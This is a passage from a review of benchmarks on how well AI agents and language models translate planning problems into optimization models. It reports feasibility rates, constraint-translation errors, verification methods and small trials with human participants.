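| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% | 100.6% |
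| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.6% | 100.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.4% | 100.0% |
| Hy3 | 45.2% | 96.9% |

The agents' usable deliveries were about as good as the expert's work. The agents fell behind because many of their deliveries broke a rule, which made them infeasible. If infeasible deliveries score zero, Grok 4.6 reaches 86.6% of the expert level, and these deliveries account for about 86% of the shortfall.

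The comparison somewhat favors the experts, because the benchmark includes only those expert solutions that clients accepted. Their feasibility is therefore 100% by construction, and the experts' rejected drafts don't count. The agents' own rates are still informative, because a company that received an unusable plan in one case out of eight would have to check every plan.

The agents could ask the simulated client up to 200 questions, but almost all the questions they asked (87% to 98%, depending on the language model) came before they had written any substantive solver code. Later questions were sometimes more productive. When Hy4 preview had a complete draft that had not yet passed its own checks, 71% of its questions led to a confirmed fix. For questions asked before any substantive code was written, no language model exceeded 37%. A higher rate is expected for later questions because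 they usually concern a specific fault, but the pattern still suggests that agents should ask more questions once they have a draft.

For six tasks about bike sharing, the decisions were checked, and human experts also reviewed the code. The client wanted the plans to be made with a particular method for handling uncertain demand, and a program that ignores that method can still produce a feasible plan.

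### Checking answers against the original constraints

Other benchmarks also judge the returned decision rather than compare the agent's model with a reference. Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns (2025), in *DCP-Bench-Open*, explain that two correct models can use such different variables that there is no reliable general way to match them. Their benchmark extends CP-Bench from 101 problems to 164. It accepts an answer that satisfies the reference model's constraints and, for optimization problems, achieves the best possible objective value.

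OpenAI's GPT-5.1 solved 70.1% of the problems in a single attempt using the modeling library CPMpy. When it generated ten versions, took the most common solution and then reviewed its own work, it solved 91%. Only two of the 15 remaining failures involved a crash or badly formatted output. In the other 13, the code ran without errors but gave a wrong answer or none.

Repairing crashes can make matters worse, because a user would notice a crash but might accept a wrong timetable from a program that runs. After one round of self-review, programs by the language model Kimi K2 had 16 errors that a computer can detect, down from 37. But the number of modeling errors rose from 17 to 31, because some of the repaired programs now ran and solved the wrong problem.

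Success on one data set also didn't guarantee success on others. For 23 problems, Michailidis and colleagues ran each program on additional data sets that the language model hadn't seen. GPT-5.1 solved 78.3% of these problems on the data in the prompt, but only 60.9% on all the data sets.

Reference models can be wrong too. Some in the original CP-Bench contained symmetry-breaking constraints that the problem description didn't mention. These narrowed the decision space by excluding valid answers, so agents could lose marks for choosing a good option. Michailidis and colleagues removed the constraints. Another benchmark, *CP-SynC* (2026), had to be corrected in the same way.

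Results were lower on two harder tests. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) set 107 tasks with several data files each, and the best of 14 agents passed 35.5%. To pass, an agent has to meet a quality threshold as well as the hard constraints, so this figure isn't comparable with the feasibility rates in OR-License. *ConstraintBench* (2026) asked language models for decisions directly, without a solver. The best model satisfied all the constraints in 65.0% of 200 tasks, and none found a feasible and optimal answer in more than 30.5%. In crew assignment, the models' average feasibility was 0.8%.

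### Constraints that agents drop or add

A failed answer doesn't reveal what went wrong in the model. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, looked inside programs that three language models had written for 100 problems. They concentrated on cases in which the solver accepted a solution that the original problem forbids, and examined the 12 problems responsible for most of them. Every case they audited was a mistranslation of the problem description:

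- In 38% of the cases, the agent had dropped one or two constraints from a long description.
- In 36%, the agent's variables didn't correspond properly to the answer it had to return.
- In 16%, the agent had recognized a familiar problem and modeled that one instead.
- In 10%, it had misread a special value in the data, such as a zero that didn't mean "no connection".

The second group resembles the misread schedules in the San Francisco study, which suggests that a translation script written by the developer would help well beyond ten schools.

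Returned answers were more often correct when the language model used a solver. When GPT-5.3-Codex wrote its own search procedure in Python, 81.2% of the answers it returned were correct, compared with 89.3% when it called a solver from Python. Asking for speed as well made little difference for the two stronger language models, but when DeepSeek-V3.2 used the solver, it lowered the share of correct answers from 83.9% to 67.8%. One recurring fault was a "tight" bound that the language model had added without proving it. Such a bound can exclude real options, like the invalid cuts that Robbins and colleagues found.

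*ORSMT* (2026) compares the mathematical model that a language model writes down with the code it then produces. In 951 pairs that the software could analyze completely, the code omitted at least one written constraint (a relaxation) in 415 and added at least one unjustified constraint (a restriction) in 546. Some pairs had both faults. Restrictions were therefore more common in this sample, although most benchmarks are better at detecting relaxations. The 951 pairs come from more than 18,000 outputs, and those that software can analyze completely may not be typical.

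Better language models seem to make different mistakes, but they still make constraint errors, such as leaving out a capacity limit. In *FrontierOR* (2026), constraint errors are the largest category for Claude Opus 4.6, at 39.1% of its errors, while programming errors are the largest for the newer Claude Fable 5. In OR-License, constraint errors make up 42.7% of Claude Opus 5's errors. These are shares of each language model's errors, so a language model with a high share may still make few errors in total.

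Some researchers look for missing constraints without a reference model by changing a number in the problem, such as a capacity, and solving again. If the best objective value hardly changes, they suspect that the constraint is missing. According to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), one such method, ReLoop, raised the share of correct models from 22.6% to 31.1% for Claude Opus. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes a version that flags a model if the value changes by less than 5%. This test can flag a correct model. In the workshop with desks and bookshelves, the best plan includes no bookshelves, so changing the limit of 70 doesn't change profit even when the constraint is there.

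### Trials with people

Studies with human participants are small, and they mostly measure things other than whether an agent builds a correct model for a person. *OptiChat* (2025) tests a chatbot that explains existing optimization models. Its 29 participants, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers with experience in optimization, wrote model descriptions and answered questions for comparison with the chatbot. In *LAPPI* (2025), 12 people each planned trips with three tools, spending up to 20 minutes on each, and then rated the experience and the resulting plans. Ratings can show whether people feel that a plan suits them, but not whether the plan is feasible, since a traveler may like an itinerary that includes a museum on a day it is closed.

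A useful trial would include deliberate errors, as *Is That Clear?* (2026) did. Its participants read an assistant's advice on three related choices, and in some replies the advice on one choice respected the participant's preference but broke a hard constraint. Researchers could similarly show parents a school schedule that omits McCoppin, or one with the wrong peak load, and record how many notice the error before accepting the schedule. They couldn't test this with Drossman and colleagues' simulated stakeholders, because the scoring function requires a time for every school.
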